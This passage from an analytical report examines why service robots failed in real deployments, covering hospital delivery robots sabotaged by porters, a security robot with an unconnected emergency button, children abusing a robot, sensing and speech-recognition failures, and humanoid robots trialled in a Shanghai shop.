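Staff also left boxes and containers in the corridors without knowing that these affected the robots. A robot that could not get around a box waited for it to be moved, sometimes until the battery ran down. Tornbjerg and Kanstrup think the hospital could not necessarily have predicted such problems without a pilot. The boxes, at least, seem predictable, since anyone walking through the basement before the purchase could have seen them.

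The kitchen's deputy manager described a robot's trip to fetch a cart in seven steps, but the trip Tornbjerg Eriksen watched took 28 steps. During that trip, a healthcare worker stepped out in front of the robot, which stopped, flashed its lights and repeatedly asked her to step back. A kitchen worker then arrived with a cart of hot meals and could not get past. Both women waited five minutes for the robot to start again.

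Eight of the 16 kitchen staff did some of the robots' work themselves because they felt the robots were unreliable. A tablet showed where each robot was but not what it was doing. Older staff used the robots more, mostly on the morning shift, because the carts were heavy. One younger worker said that many younger colleagues skipped the robots and that waiting for one in the afternoon could mean clean dishes were not ready in time. The robots may therefore have done what the hospital wanted for the staff most in need of relief from back strain.

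### Why the porters interfered

The porters were much more hostile. Tornbjerg and Kanstrup found that frustrated workers commonly switched the robots off, locked them in rooms or poured food into them. Some porters also put things in the spots where the robots were due to leave their carts.

Tornbjerg Eriksen attributes the hostility to a "benefit factor", meaning that staff who gained nothing from the robots were the most likely to be frustrated by them. A kitchen worker put up with a slow robot because it moved her carts, while a porter who got no help from it was stuck driving his truck behind it in a corridor too narrow for overtaking. Another time, a porter braked just in time to avoid a robot and was about to reverse to make room when it detected him. The robot stopped and sounded its alarm for five minutes, keeping him from his work.

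The robots had also taken over the food trolleys that porters used to move. One kitchen worker thought the porters saw the robots as a threat to their profession. This is a colleague's interpretation, but it fits the porters' complaints that the robots were in their way.

The trouble built up in this order:

1. In a narrow corridor, people could hardly avoid coming close to a robot.
2. The robot stopped for safety and blocked the way.
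3. A porter lost time and got nothing in return.
4. The porter switched the robot off or put something in its path.
5. The kitchen worker's cart did not arrive, and she could not tell whether a fault or a colleague was to blame.
6. She stopped relying on the robot and moved the next cart herself.

The sabotage could also delay the porters themselves, because a robot that met an obstacle would stop in the middle of the corridor and hold up the next truck. Better sensing alone would not have solved this, since the robots had correctly detected people nearby. There was an environment gap, because the robots needed more space than the basement had and more patience than the people there showed. There was probably also a requirement gap, because the hospital's stated aim covered only the kitchen staff, and even a robot that drove its route perfectly would have been slower than the porters' trucks.

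Neither publication reports how often the sabotage happened, and some accounts may be second-hand, since "war stories" was one of the themes in the interviews. But the robots had been in use for four years by then, so the sabotage was not just an early difficulty.

The hospital could have foreseen some hostility. The kitchen manager said that she and her colleagues had named the robots after a man and his cow in a Danish children's story, partly to make people "milder" towards them. When porters were rude, she told them that Berta, the one named after the cow, could get upset. This didn't win over one porter, who called the robots "not just one, but two pains in my ass". By 2013, a published account had also described hospital staff kicking and cursing at a delivery robot that interrupted them. It was predictable that someone in a hurry would use the large red stop button, though nobody could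 have predicted the food.

### The other two hospitals

Tornbjerg Eriksen also visited hospitals in Aabenraa, which belongs to the same organisation as Sønderborg, and Odense.

| | Sønderborg | Aabenraa | Odense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visit | May 2020 | July 2020 | November 2022 |
| Robots | Two, from 2016 | Eight, five from 2012 and three from late 2019 | Two, one in its fifth year and one three weeks old |
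| Load | Kitchen carts | Kitchen carts | Blood samples |
| Space | Narrow basement with trucks | Some open areas, shared lifts | Wide corridors, shared lift |
| Who dealt with faults | Kitchen staff, with help from the supplier | A technician with other duties | A technical manager who had built part of the robots |
| Deliberate interference | Switching off, locking up, pouring in food | Pressing stop buttons | None in her findings |

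In Aabenraa, the robots were TUGs, the same make that had divided opinion between maternity and cancer wards. Kitchen staff liked them when they ran on time, but often found them standing still. Usually the robots were waiting their turn, because the software allowed only one at a time into a zone such as the kitchen. Staff took this for a fault and called the technician, who said that the problem often solved itself within ten minutes. A "waiting for another robot" message on the machine might have prevented many of those calls.

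The waiting still caused problems. A day's dirty dishes could arrive in the evening, when one person had to wash them all. Porters added to the delays by pressing the robots' emergency stop buttons, especially around the lifts. A robot waited for a lift to be empty and then took control of it, so staff had to wait for it to finish. Aabenraa had more space than Sønderborg and had a technician, yet its porters also interfered where robots delayed them. This suggests that lost time matters more than narrow corridors themselves. The evidence is limited, because Tornbjerg Eriksen interviewed only two porters there and most of the robots were parked during building work.

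The Odense robots had fewer problems. They saved staff about eight kilometres of walking, or two and a half hours, a day. The technical manager could fix most faults from his phone and aimed to start within five minutes of hearing about one. Laboratory staff decorated the older robot for Christmas and put the decorations back when the manager removed them.

He had decided against using robots in the Odense basement, where there were trucks, beds and cyclists. He told Tornbjerg Eriksen that the corridors were too narrow and that the hospital had tested the idea and it hadn't worked. A short trial at Sønderborg would presumably have revealed the blocked corridors, though perhaps not the sabotage, because resentment can take weeks to build up.

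Odense and Sønderborg differed in their corridors, support, loads and which staff benefited, so the comparison cannot show which difference mattered most. Staff at Odense may also have been reluctant to criticise the robots. The technical manager had introduced Tornbjerg Eriksen to them, and one employee told her in confidence that the robots kept stopping and sometimes stood face to face, each asking the other to step aside. The employee felt unable to tell the manager this because he thought the robots were so fantastic.

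People carried on as usual in Odense too. A woman who delivered the hospital's post parked her scooter as close to the wall as she could, and several times came back to find it on its side and the letters on the floor. Witnesses told her that the newer robot, which could not detect low objects, had knocked it over. She complained to the children's hospital, where the robot started its trips, but the problem lasted only because her complaints never reached the technical manager. When Tornbjerg Eriksen told him about it, he immediately reprogrammed the robot to stay away from the wall where she parked.

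### An emergency button that did not reach the police

Staff in Aabenraa could ask the technician why a robot was standing still, but a member of the public in an emergency has no time to find out what a robot can do.

In June 2019, the police in Huntington Park, a city near Los Angeles, began using a security robot officially named HP RoboCop to patrol a park. It was about five feet tall, with "POLICE" on its body and an emergency alert button. The city leased it from Knightscope, whose robots had already hit a toddler and fallen into a fountain elsewhere. A few months later, a fight broke out in the car park, and a visitor named Cogo Guebara ran to the robot and pressed the button repeatedly. It told her to step out of the way. She crouched in front of the camera in case it needed to see her face, but that didn't help either.

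Rudy Espericuta, who was with her, called 911. About 15 minutes later, an ambulance crew took away a woman with a bleeding head. The robot was still driving its route, pausing now and then to ask visitors to keep the park clean.

The AI Incident Database lists the event under a headline in which the robot "ignored" a bystander. But in the original report, NBC News' *A RoboCop, a park and a fight* (2019), police chief Cosme Lozano said that the button was not yet connected to his department and that calls went to Knightscope instead. The robot's live video also went only to Knightscope. NBC does not report whether anyone at the company received Guebara's call, so the button may have reached the wrong people or may not have worked at all.

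Lozano said the police were not advertising these features because they were still working out how to use them. For the same reason, the park had no sign explaining the robot. Visitors therefore had to judge it by the button and the word "POLICE". One asked NBC whether she should still call 911. A snack-bar worker said people felt secure enough with the robot there to leave their children.

Pressing an emergency button in an emergency is entirely foreseeable. Whoever left the button exposed assumed that people would not use a feature nobody had advertised. A cover, or a notice telling people to dial 911, would have been enough.

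Knightscope had a reason to say little about what the robot could do. Stacey Stephens, an executive vice president, confirmed to NBC News that the public's uncertainty about the robot's abilities helped it deter crime. A thief who overestimates the robot may go somewhere else, but someone who needs help may overestimate it too. Deterrence is a reasonable argument for keeping quiet about the cameras, but it doesn't justify leaving people to guess what the button does, since a notice could explain the button without mentioning anything else.

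By February 2020 the button did reach police dispatchers, according to Knightscope's *What Happened in Huntington Park?* (2020). The company also published a police analysis comparing June to December 2019 with the same months of 2018, before the robot arrived. Crime and incident reports in the park fell from 48 to 26 and citations from 120 to 38, while arrests rose from 11 to 14.

The fall in crime reports is larger than chance would usually produce, but the analysis did not compare the park with one that had no robot. The number of citations also depends on how many officers are there to write them. The analysis describes the robot as operating at full capacity throughout the period, which is hard to reconcile with what Lozano told NBC during it. If people pressed the unconnected button and believed they had called the police, the button could have reduced recorded incidents.

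### Children in a shopping centre

Children may obstruct a robot even when they have no grievance against it. At a shopping complex in Osaka, Dražen Brščić and other researchers tested Robovie 2, a remotely operated robot that politely asked anyone in its way to step aside and turned back if they did not. IEEE Spectrum's *Children Beating Up Robot Inspires New Escape Maneuver System* reports that children repeatedly blocked its path, especially when in groups without an adult. One child called it an idiot eight times, and some went on to kick or punch it.

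In a related study, Tatsuya Nomura and colleagues interviewed 23 children aged five to nine who had seriously abused the robot. Seventeen described it as human-like and three as machine-like, and about half thought their behaviour was stressful or painful for it. Based on the percentages in Elektor's *Robot Gets New Routines to Escape Bullying Children*, eight said they did it because they enjoyed it, five because they were curious and four because they were following other children. One child wanted to threaten the robot.

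A human-like appearance evidently does not protect a robot from abuse by children. The interviews cannot show whether it made abuse more or less likely, because the researchers did not interview children who left the robot alone, and those children might have found it even more human-like. The robot's polite requests may have been part of the fun, since a child curious about how it reacts could stand in front of it and see it talk and then turn around every time.

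Brščić's team built a planner to help the robot leave before abuse started. They used their observations to make a statistical model of when abuse happened, and combined it with a simulation of how pedestrians move. As the robot drove around, it estimated the probability of abuse from how long an interaction had lasted, how many pedestrians were nearby, and whether those people were taller or shorter than 1.4 metres. If the risk was high, it headed for a busier area or a taller person, because the team hoped an adult would step in.

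The planner reduced abuse when the researchers tried it in the real shopping centre. Height is only a rough guide to age, though, so the robot could mistake someone in a wheelchair for a child and a tall 12-year-old for a protector. A robot that leaves whenever children gather may also leave its work unfinished. Leaving would have suited the manager of the Japanese bedding shop, who did not want child traffic, but in a toy shop the robot would be avoiding its customers. In Sønderborg, the planner would have sent the robots towards the porters.

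Another approach is to make abusing the robot boring. One team built a robot that could pull its head and limbs into a shell and temporarily stop responding. In tests, hiding reduced children's abuse without losing their interest, as long as it lasted a suitable length of time.

The Osaka team first presented both studies in 2015, so a company that puts a robot among unsupervised children today can foresee that they might block its way.

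### Attacks on delivery robots in 2026

Adults have been attacking food delivery robots on American pavements. The Business Times' *This robot will deliver your food, if it doesn't get smashed first* (2026), a *New York Times* story, describes several attacks within a year. A crowd in Los Angeles surrounded a robot and pounded it, and a man in Miami tried to throw one off a bridge. In Sacramento, three men filmed themselves knocking one over and slamming it on the pavement. Their video, captioned "Protecting the world from AI", got nearly 2.5 million views.

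Jag Gonzalez found a robot lying face down in Los Angeles and set it upright because it could not stand up by itself. Three hours later he found it on another corner, where an unsteady pedestrian was kicking it. The man told the robot "You suck" and kicked it again. Gonzalez, who had rescued robots before, was doing support work for a company that did not employ him.

Some people obstruct the robots without damaging them. On 14 October 2026, police arrested Carolyn Marvin, a 78-year-old retired professor, for standing in front of a delivery robot in Philadelphia. She had made a habit of this, according to *This retired professor was arrested for blocking a delivery robot* (Sottile, 2026), and says she will do it again. *78-Year-Old Woman Hauled Off In Handcuffs After Blocking Delivery Robot* (Wilkins, 2026) describes her action as a peaceful stand against the robots taking over her neighbourhood.

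These accounts do not show how common attacks are, because none gives a rate per delivery and a video of a robot being smashed attracts far more attention than one of a routine delivery. The attackers' motives varied. Marvin was protesting, while the Sacramento men had an audience to entertain, whatever they thought of AI. The man who kicked the robot in Los Angeles may have had no reason he could have explained afterward.

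### Sabotage as a verdict or as misuse

Sabotage can be seen as workers' judgment of a deployment. The porters in Sønderborg lost time every day to robots that did nothing for them, and they could switch the robots off but not withdraw them. On this view, the hospital should treat a robot full of food as a complaint about the deployment.

The opposing view is that sabotage is misuse and the saboteur is responsible for it. A porter who locks a robot in a room also harms a kitchen colleague who still needs her carts moved. Even if his complaint is fair, the deployment isn't necessarily bad. If the robots saved older kitchen workers from injury, some delay to the porters might have been acceptable. Sabotage can show that a deployment burdens one group, but not whether that burden outweighs the benefit to others.

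If sabotage is a verdict on the robot rather than misuse, it should be most common among the people the robot burdens, and should decline when the burden does. Sønderborg could have kept the robots out of the corridors at the porters' busiest times, or had them tow trolleys for the porters. If the interference had continued anyway, misuse would have been the better explanation. The hospital does not seem to have tried either change, but porters interfered with the robots at both Sønderborg and Aabenraa, which favours the verdict view there. The Osaka children fit the misuse view better, because the robot did not burden them and several said they enjoyed hurting it.

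Designers have to expect that some people will stop a robot on purpose, regardless of who is to blame when they do. The car-safety standard ISO 21448 excludes deliberate abuse, which may be workable for a car because the driver usually has good reason not to sabotage it. But a robot in a corridor or on a pavement is surrounded by people who may gain nothing from it, and any of them can halt it by standing in the way, because designers can't remove its safety stop.

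Punishment can deter some of this behavior. The police in Huntington Park used their robot's footage to track down the people who had tipped it over. But if the Sønderborg hospital had disciplined every porter who touched a robot, the trucks would still have been stuck behind it. Marvin opposes the fleet itself, so a faster robot that kept to its lane would presumably not satisfy her.

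## Sensing and speech recognition that failed in ordinary conditions

Carolyn Marvin could halt a delivery robot by standing in front of it because the robot detected her. Other robots have missed questions in a noisy supermarket, and one rolled down some steps into a fountain. People tend to blame such failures on the sensors, which are sometimes at fault.

### From a sound or an obstacle to an action

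When a customer asks a robot where the cheese is, the microphone records her voice together with the fridges, the music and everyone else nearby. Software isolates her voice and turns it into text. Other software works out what she wants and looks up an answer, which the robot speaks. Movement depends on a similar chain. A camera or laser scanner measures how far away things are, software marks them on a map, and a planner steers the robot through the space the map shows as free.

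| Stage | Ordinary things that can break it |
|---|---|
| Picking up the voice | Background noise, a quiet speaker |
| Isolating it | Several people talking at once |
| Turning it into text | An unfamiliar accent, a small child's speech |
| Finding an answer | A question the designers left out |
| Measuring distance | Glass or water, which can let laser light through |
| Marking obstacles | A low object or a small child outside the sensors' view |
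| Driving | Loose paving, a step beside the route |

A robot can recognize a customer's question and still fail to find an answer, although the customer may not care which stage failed. Clutter can also stop a robot that perceives it correctly. The hospital robots in Sønderborg detected the boxes in their corridor but could not get around them.

### Fabio in an Edinburgh supermarket

Researchers at Heriot-Watt University put Pepper, SoftBank's child-sized humanoid, in a branch of the family-run Margiotta chain for a BBC programme. The shop named it Fabio. It had directions to hundreds of products, according to the NZ Herald, and greeted shoppers with jokes and high fives.

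The Pepper robot in a Scottish store sometimes gave no answer. Van Looveren (2018), in *Scottish store "fires" Pepper robot*, attributes this mainly to background noise that kept the robot from hearing the question. The robot also had difficulty with some accents. Both were perception failures, since it might have had an answer if it had recognised the words.

The shop's main complaint, however, was that the robot gave only general locations. Luisa Margiotta, the firm's marketing manager, told The Herald that it would give answers such as "cheese is in the fridges". The robot must have recognised the word "cheese" to say that, so a better microphone would not have helped the customer find it. The robot needed to give more exact directions or lead people to the shelf, but the shop was too cramped for it to lead them.

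The press accounts do not report how many questions failed because the robot misheard them and how many failed because it had no useful answer, but the split affects what is worth fixing. Suppose the robot recognised 80% of questions and had a useful answer to 40% of those. It would help 32% of the people who asked. Perfect speech recognition would raise that to 40%. If adding shelf numbers instead gave the robot useful answers to 90% of the questions it recognised, it would help 72% with the same microphone.

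Oliver Lemon, who led the research, told The Herald that staff found the robot helpful with customers "constantly asking where things are", the task Margiotta criticised. Even a vague answer may have spared the staff some questions. Lemon also disputed the headlines, saying "'Fired' is not what happened" in Axios' *What really happened to Fabio the robot* (2018). He had agreed to a one-week experiment, so the fact that it ended after a week does not show that the shop cut it short.

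### Why other customers gave up Pepper

Perception played a small part in the other removals that The Wall Street Journal's *Humanoid Robot Keeps Getting Fired From His Jobs* (2021) describes. A funeral company leased Pepper to chant Buddhist scriptures but returned it after it kept breaking down in practice runs. Ittokai, a nursing-home operator near Tokyo, paid about $900 a month for each of three Peppers to lead singing and exercises. Residents lost interest sooner than the company expected, the robot knew few exercises, and mechanical errors stopped it mid-shift. Ittokai stopped using the robots after three years, having spent about $97,000 if the price stayed the same. The bank Mizuho also stopped using Pepper but would not say why.

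A private owner had a clearer perception problem. Tsutsumu Ishikawa, a technology journalist, said his Pepper could not recognise his family's faces or hold a proper conversation. When it returned from a sensor repair, it greeted him with "Nice to meet you!" It may have failed to recognise his face again, or it may have lost its stored record of the family.

SoftBank stopped producing Pepper in August 2020, but this became public only in June 2021. Nussey, in *SoftBank shrinks robotics business, stops Pepper production*, cites unnamed sources who said that limited functions and unreliability had hurt sales, and that clashes between French engineers and managers in Tokyo had hurt development. One source said SoftBank had made 27,000 of the robots in total. A SoftBank spokeswoman told Fortune (2021) that assembly had stopped after unsold robots piled up, and that it might resume. Two of Nussey's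 sources said restarting would be costly.

Bloomberg's *SoftBank Halts Production of $1,800 Pepper Humanoid Robot* (2021) adds that Pepper's "emotion engine", its main selling point, switched between states too quickly and unnaturally. When Pepper first appeared, people often asked whether it could vacuum. SoftBank later introduced a floor-cleaning robot, Whiz. People evidently wanted Pepper to do useful work that it couldn't do, and better sensing would not have changed that.

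According to Ashkenazi and colleagues, people have generally responded well to Pepper and other social robots in public places, although the robots' limited sight and hearing sometimes interfered, and novelty may account for some of the enthusiasm.

### A toddler at Stanford Shopping Center

On 7 July 2016, a K5 security robot and a 16-month-old boy collided at a mall in Palo Alto, California. The robot was five feet tall and weighed 300 pounds. Its maker, Knightscope, later had a robot in a Los Angeles-area park whose emergency button did not reach the police.

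Before the company replied, the boy's mother, Tiffany Teng, said in a report carried by ABC7 New York that the robot hit her son's head, he fell face down, and the robot kept moving and ran over his right foot. She told The Mercury News (*Stanford Shopping Center*, 2016) that she pushed against the robot but could not stop it, and that her husband had to pull the boy away. The boy had a scrape and swelling but no serious injury. The mall took its K5s out of use while it investigated.

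Knightscope (2016) described the event differently in a public statement. The boy ran towards the robot, which veered left to avoid him. He then ran backwards into its front quarter, and the robot stopped as he fell. The company called this a "freakish accident".

Teng later told KTVU (*Shopping center docks security robots after child injured in accident*) that she had seen her son bump into the robot before it ran over his foot. Both sides agree that he hit the robot, so the dispute is mostly about whether it stopped. The company's account of this varied. In KTVU's summary of the robot's video, the robot stopped before the boy ran into it, but in the company's written statement, it stopped on contact.

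As evidence that the robot had not run over the toddler, Knightscope said that its sensors recorded no vibration alert and its motors did not fault as they would on meeting an obstacle. This is good evidence only if a toddler's foot is enough to trigger them, and the company's statement describes no test of that. If Teng pushed the robot as hard as she remembered, the motors might have registered it, so the lack of a fault slightly favours the company's account, but the force needed to make them fault is also unknown.

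According to the statement, the K5 had nearly 30 sensors, including lasers and sonar, and could sense its surroundings at distances from under an inch to over 300 feet. *K5 Security Robot Runs Over Toddler at California Mall* (Crowe, 2016) also lists radar and thermal imaging. Readers cannot tell from the range alone how small an object the robot can detect or whether it has blind spots close to the ground.

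Knightscope also pointed to 25,000 miles without an earlier reported incident, though a security guard had told Teng that a robot hit another child days before. Even if the reported injury was the only one, one injury in 25,000 miles is compatible with a true rate anywhere between about one in 4,500 miles and one in a million. The total also doesn't distinguish miles driven through empty car parks from miles driven near small children.

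### Loose bricks above a fountain

A year later, another K5 fell down four steps into a fountain at Washington Harbour, an office and shopping complex in Washington. According to USA Today's *Security robot drowns in a fountain* (2017), the robot had arrived the week before and was days from becoming fully autonomous. A representative of the property manager told VICE that the deployment was a pilot.

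One early article, collected in the AI Incident Database, blamed a fountain with stairs, a common feature that the robot was "not built to handle". Knightscope recovered the robot's data and gave a different explanation. *The 'suicidal robot' that drowned in a fountain didn't kill itself* (Keating, 2017) reports that the company found the K5 had skidded on a "loose brick surface" while mapping the grounds, and that an algorithm had failed to detect the uneven ground.

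If the company is right, the robot was already sliding, so detecting the steps and the water would not have been enough. It needed either to detect the loose bricks or to stay far enough from the steps that a skid would do no harm. Keeping that distance would have required no new sensor, because someone could have walked the route beforehand and marked the steps as out of bounds.

Knightscope called the accident isolated, replaced the robot, and argued that autonomous technology has to develop in real surroundings instead of a laboratory. A pilot is a good way to find hazards such as loose bricks, but while the robot is still learning a site, a person could accompany it or a temporary barrier could be placed at the top of the steps.

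### Staged failures on a hospital cart

Batra, Pioldi and colleagues (2026), in *RFM-HRI*, staged robot failures so that they could compare people's reactions. Researchers studying real accidents usually have to rely on whatever witnesses and machines recorded. The robot was a crash cart, which holds the drugs and equipment that hospital staff need in an emergency. It told people which drawer to open and lit it up. An operator beside or behind the cart controlled it, but participants believed that it worked by itself and the operator was only supervising.

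Three years of observing such robots in emergency medicine had suggested four types of failure:

| Failure | What the robot did | Is it a perception failure? |
|---|---|---|
| Speech | Said "Open the drawer" without saying which | No |
| Timing | Waited three seconds before answering | Not necessarily |
| Comprehension | Said it had not understood the request | Usually |
| Search | Pointed to the wrong drawer | Only if it misheard the item or misjudged where it was |

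The third column applies the distinction used for Fabio. "Open the drawer", like "cheese is in the fridges", is too vague to use, though the robot may have understood the request perfectly.

The study had 41 participants, 12 of them nurses or doctors in training. Each was to experience all four failures and one success in random order. The dataset has 214 samples of faces, head movements, speech and survey answers. The analysis used 189 of them, leaving out trials with more than one failure.

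In the 153 failed trials, people most often reported confusion (47), annoyance (40) or frustration (31). Confusion was most common after vague instructions and wrong drawers, while frustration was most common after delays. A robot that gives the right answer can still frustrate people if it takes three seconds to start. As the session went on, people reported confusion less often and frustration more often. When the robot succeeded, they most often reported surprise, which is understandable because four out of five attempts were meant to fail.

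Participants most often chose to have the robot recover by asking a clarifying question, and next most often by admitting its mistake. Spoken remedies made up 64% of all choices, but this may overstate the preference for speech because the survey offered some earlier participants only spoken remedies.

Because an operator caused the failures, the dataset cannot show how often a real cart would mishear a nurse. The sessions also took place outside real emergencies, where opening the wrong drawer would matter far more. Real errors can still occur alongside staged ones. *Signal or 'Noise'* (2026) describes a public trial of a coffee robot in which researchers programmed at most one error per coffee, but some orders also had errors that the developers had not expected.

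### What speech recognition can do now

Background noise is much less of an obstacle than it was for Fabio. *Human-robot conversation with multiple participants in noisy public spaces* (Lala, Muthukumaran and colleagues, 2026) describes talking robots in a crowded pavilion at Expo 2025 in Osaka. The system used one inexpensive four-channel microphone array. Software enhanced speech from several directions, and a separate camera tracked where the visitor stood so the system could listen in the right direction as a robot turned.

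In a laboratory test before the Expo, the system got 6.71% of characters wrong when a person spoke to a robot from a metre away, whether the robot stood still or rotated. The error rate was 7.18% with loud simulated background noise, and 7.87% with a hand-held microphone and no robot. The published figures come from one speaker, though others had similar results, so these differences are too small to rank the conditions. But the test suggests that noise added little error.

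The Japanese for "Where is the cheese?" has about nine characters. At a 7% character error rate, nearly half of such questions would contain at least one wrong character if errors were independent. But errors tend to cluster, and a language model can often recover the meaning from an imperfect transcript, so the robot would probably misunderstand far fewer than half.

About 7,300 people entered the Expo pavilion over six days in August, and an android called ERICA held 513 conversations, some with two people at once. Reverberation, other exhibits and sometimes heavy rain added to the noise. Lala and colleagues report that the system recognised speech successfully in most cases, but privacy rules prevented them from collecting data, so they could not calculate an error rate for the Expo.

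The microphones still missed people who spoke too quietly. In another demonstration, a visitor talked with two small mobile robots, one of which spoke for a remote operator. Some visitors turned to the other robot, but its microphones were not in use and it spoke only on the operator's command, so it stayed silent and the conversation stalled. ERICA mostly did not have to work out who was speaking to whom, because its two visitors sat in fixed seats and took turns as the main speaker.

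Accents and unusual voices need separate tests. Pekarek Rosin, Gachot and colleagues (2025), in *Talking to Robots*, ran four speech recognisers on eight collections of recordings. They measured the word error rate,

$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

where *S* is the number of words the software replaced with others, *D* the number it left out, *I* the number it added, and *N* the number the person actually said. If someone says "milk" and the software writes five unrelated words, the rate is 500%.

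| Type of speech | Lowest error rate of the four | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Accented | 5.9% | 10.5% |
| Spontaneous | 17.6% | 24.4% |
| Noisy | 19.1% | 31.2% |
| Children and older people | 47.7% | 148.0% |
| Impaired | 86.1% | 258.5% |

The accent results are encouraging for a shop like Margiotta, although much of the speech was read aloud. The noise figures look worse than the Expo system's, but they average two very different collections of recordings. In one, volunteers read sentences, and error rates were 3% to 9%. In the other, people with dementia and comparison speakers told stories and did memory tasks, and error rates were 33% to 58%. Noise may explain only part of the higher rates.

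The error rates for children and impaired speech are also hard to apply to a toy shop. Recordings of children with a cleft lip and palate saying syllables and short words in speech therapy raised the averages, because the software often added words the children had not said. The recordings did not come from robots, and the recognisers date from 2023 and 2024, so newer ones may do better. Still, short commands and older speakers are common in hospitals, and a maker that has tested its robot only with fluent adults cannot assume it will recognise either.

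Recognition can still cause trouble in shops today, as Sota's mishearings did at the Japanese bedding shop.

### Detecting glass and other obstacles

A laser scanner, or LiDAR, measures distance from light that bounces back. Glass often lets the light through or reflects it elsewhere, so the robot's map can show open space where there is a glass wall. *Enhancing Glass Surface Reconstruction via Depth Prior for Robot Navigation* (2026) notes that LiDAR detects glass reliably mainly when the scanner is close to the glass and facing it nearly head-on. Other sensors can help, but they add cost and may be too slow or give too little detail.

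Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *GlassGuard*, combine a camera with LiDAR. The method works in four steps:

1. An image model finds glass in the camera picture.
2. Software looks for laser returns from the frame, which reflects light better than the pane, and proposes where the pane stands.
3. It compares the proposed direction with the edges in the picture and rejects a pane that points the wrong way.
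4. As the robot moves, it removes panes that no longer match the picture or that cross floor the robot has seen to be open.

The checks exist because adding glass in the wrong place is also a failure. If the software places a ten-metre pane correctly at one end but gets its angle wrong by five degrees, the far end is almost 90 centimetres out of place, which could block a doorway.

Over 2.1 kilometres of driving in nine building-scale settings, GlassGuard covered 82% of the glass, while earlier methods given the same images covered at most 61%. It also produced five to 17 times fewer false obstacles per frame. A version with a panoramic camera covered 85%. These figures measure how much of the glass was mapped, not how many collisions were avoided. The missing 15% to 18% matters most if it lies across the robot's route.

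Ultrasound can also detect clear surfaces, because sound can bounce off a surface that light passes through. *Saranga* (2026) describes low-power ultrasound sensors for palm-sized drones, and a test with walls of clear plastic film less than 0.02 millimetres thick. It lists glass, water and clear acrylic as materials that still often trouble LiDAR and other depth sensors.

Neither test covers toddlers or low objects, such as the parked scooter that a robot at the Odense hospital knocked over in 2022. Better glass detection would not have prevented that collision.

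### Conditions nobody listed

The term "brittle perception" suggests a defect in the sensors or software, even when the problem is an ordinary condition that nobody listed when planning the deployment, such as snoring beside the talking doll in Sasebo. Somebody could have found such a problem by spending time at the site, and might have solved it without a better sensor.

| Trouble | Could someone have listed the condition? | Would listing it have been enough? |
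|---|---|---|
| Fabio missed questions | Yes, shops are noisy and customers have accents | Perhaps, with a quieter spot or a touchscreen |
| Fabio gave vague directions | It had recognised the question | No, it needed better answers |
| Pepper did not recognise a family | Yes, SoftBank sold it as a home companion | No, it needed better recognition |
| A toddler ran into the K5, by Knightscope's account | Yes, toddlers change direction suddenly | Perhaps, by keeping further away from children |
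| The K5 ran over his foot, by his mother's account | Yes | No, it had to detect him and stop |
| The K5 fell into a fountain | Yes, from a walk along the route | Yes, by keeping it away from the steps |
| An Expo visitor spoke to the wrong robot | Yes, people face whoever they are talking to | Probably, by using that robot's microphones |
| An Expo visitor spoke too quietly | Yes | Only if a prompt to speak up worked |
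| Glass was missing from a robot's map | Yes | Perhaps, with opaque strips on the glass |

In every case where perception was at fault, someone could have listed the condition that caused the failure. It is harder to establish whether anyone did, because most of the manuals and contracts are private. Listing the condition would clearly have been enough to prevent the failure at the fountain, but it could not have improved Pepper's face recognition.

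But if every unlisted condition counts as an environment gap, a maker can avoid responsibility for poor sensing by listing few conditions. A fairer rule is to treat the ordinary features of an advertised workplace as stated conditions. A company that sells a robot to patrol shopping malls has implicitly promised that it can cope with small children, so Teng's account describes a performance shortfall even if the manual doesn't mention them. Fabio was a research prototype on a one-week trial, and its makers had promised much less.

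Makers can still openly exclude conditions from a robot's specification. But a robot whose manual rules out glass walls would be unsuitable for many hotel lobbies, and a hotel would need to know that before buying it.

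## General-purpose robots and language-model agents tried in shops

Walmart's shelf scanners could find gaps on the shelves, and the robot in the Edinburgh supermarket could tell customers where the cheese was, but neither could handle the goods. Some of the robots that companies put into shops in 2026 can do both kinds of work, and one also wipes tables. Since 2025, companies have also let language models run small shops, choosing the stock, setting prices and answering customers.

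### From an instruction to a movement or a purchase

A general-purpose robot usually relies on two AI models, as Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues explain in *Butter-Bench* (2025). One, the orchestrator, is a large language model that interprets the instruction, plans the steps and deals with people. The other, the executor, turns camera images and a short command into gripper positions and joint angles, which software converts into motor signals.

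The Chinese company AgiBot divides the work of its G2 humanoid in a similar way. 新智元's *全网200万人爆笑围观，6个机器人熬夜极限pk，4台卷王成功上岸* (2026), a report from a Chinese technology outlet, describes how a G2 hangs a bag of crisps on a shop display:

1. Vision software builds a three-dimensional picture of the shelf and identifies the bag and the hook.
2. The planning software, Genie Master, chooses which bag to take, at what angle to grip it and how to turn the wrist.
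3. An action model converts the plan into joint movements and adjusts the grip using touch and sight.
4. The result goes back to Genie Master, which can plan another attempt if the bag missed the hook.

Overnight, the software condenses the day's successes and failures into tips for all the robots. One tip is to use the wrist camera when something blocks the view of a small hook.

A language-model agent can work without a robot body. A program gives the model a description of the situation and a list of tools, such as searching the web or changing a price. The model picks a tool, the program runs it and reports the result, and the cycle repeats. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so an agent that works for weeks also needs somewhere to keep notes.

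A TUG robot only tows hospital carts, and a Tally robot only photographs shelves. With a general system, the owner sets the task in ordinary language and the model works out steps that no engineer wrote down, so the system may do something that neither the maker nor the shop had considered.

### Six robots in a Shanghai shop

For 24 hours from 10 a.m. on 2 November 2026, AgiBot ran six G2 robots in a Shanghai convenience store that stayed open to customers. More than two million people watched the livestream. The shop was smaller than 100 square metres, so a robot filling a shelf could easily block the way to the drinks. According to 紫牛新闻's *会吐槽“工作好难”还会调侃回应刁难* (2026), invited guests deliberately made trouble by asking for sugar-free cola, which looked almost the same as the ordinary kind, jumbling the chewing gum and blocking the aisle.

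Gasgoo's *AgiBot's Convenience Store Test* (2026) gives the number of tasks and the verdict for each robot. The list of problems below also draws on 新智元 and on Pan Ge's *第一批打工的人形机器人，有的已经失业了* (2026), an analysis published two weeks later.

| Job | Tasks completed | Verdict | Reported trouble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greeting customers | 683 | Passed | – |
| Fetching and packing goods | 369 | Passed | Handed over a cola too roughly |
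| Patrolling and restocking shelves | 277 | Failed | Lacked initiative |
| Making coffee | 147 | Passed | Did not update orders at a busy time |
| Clearing tables | 128 | Failed | Left the shop, scrubbed a wood pattern |
| Serving hot food | 126 | Passed | Tore a bun, dropped corn |

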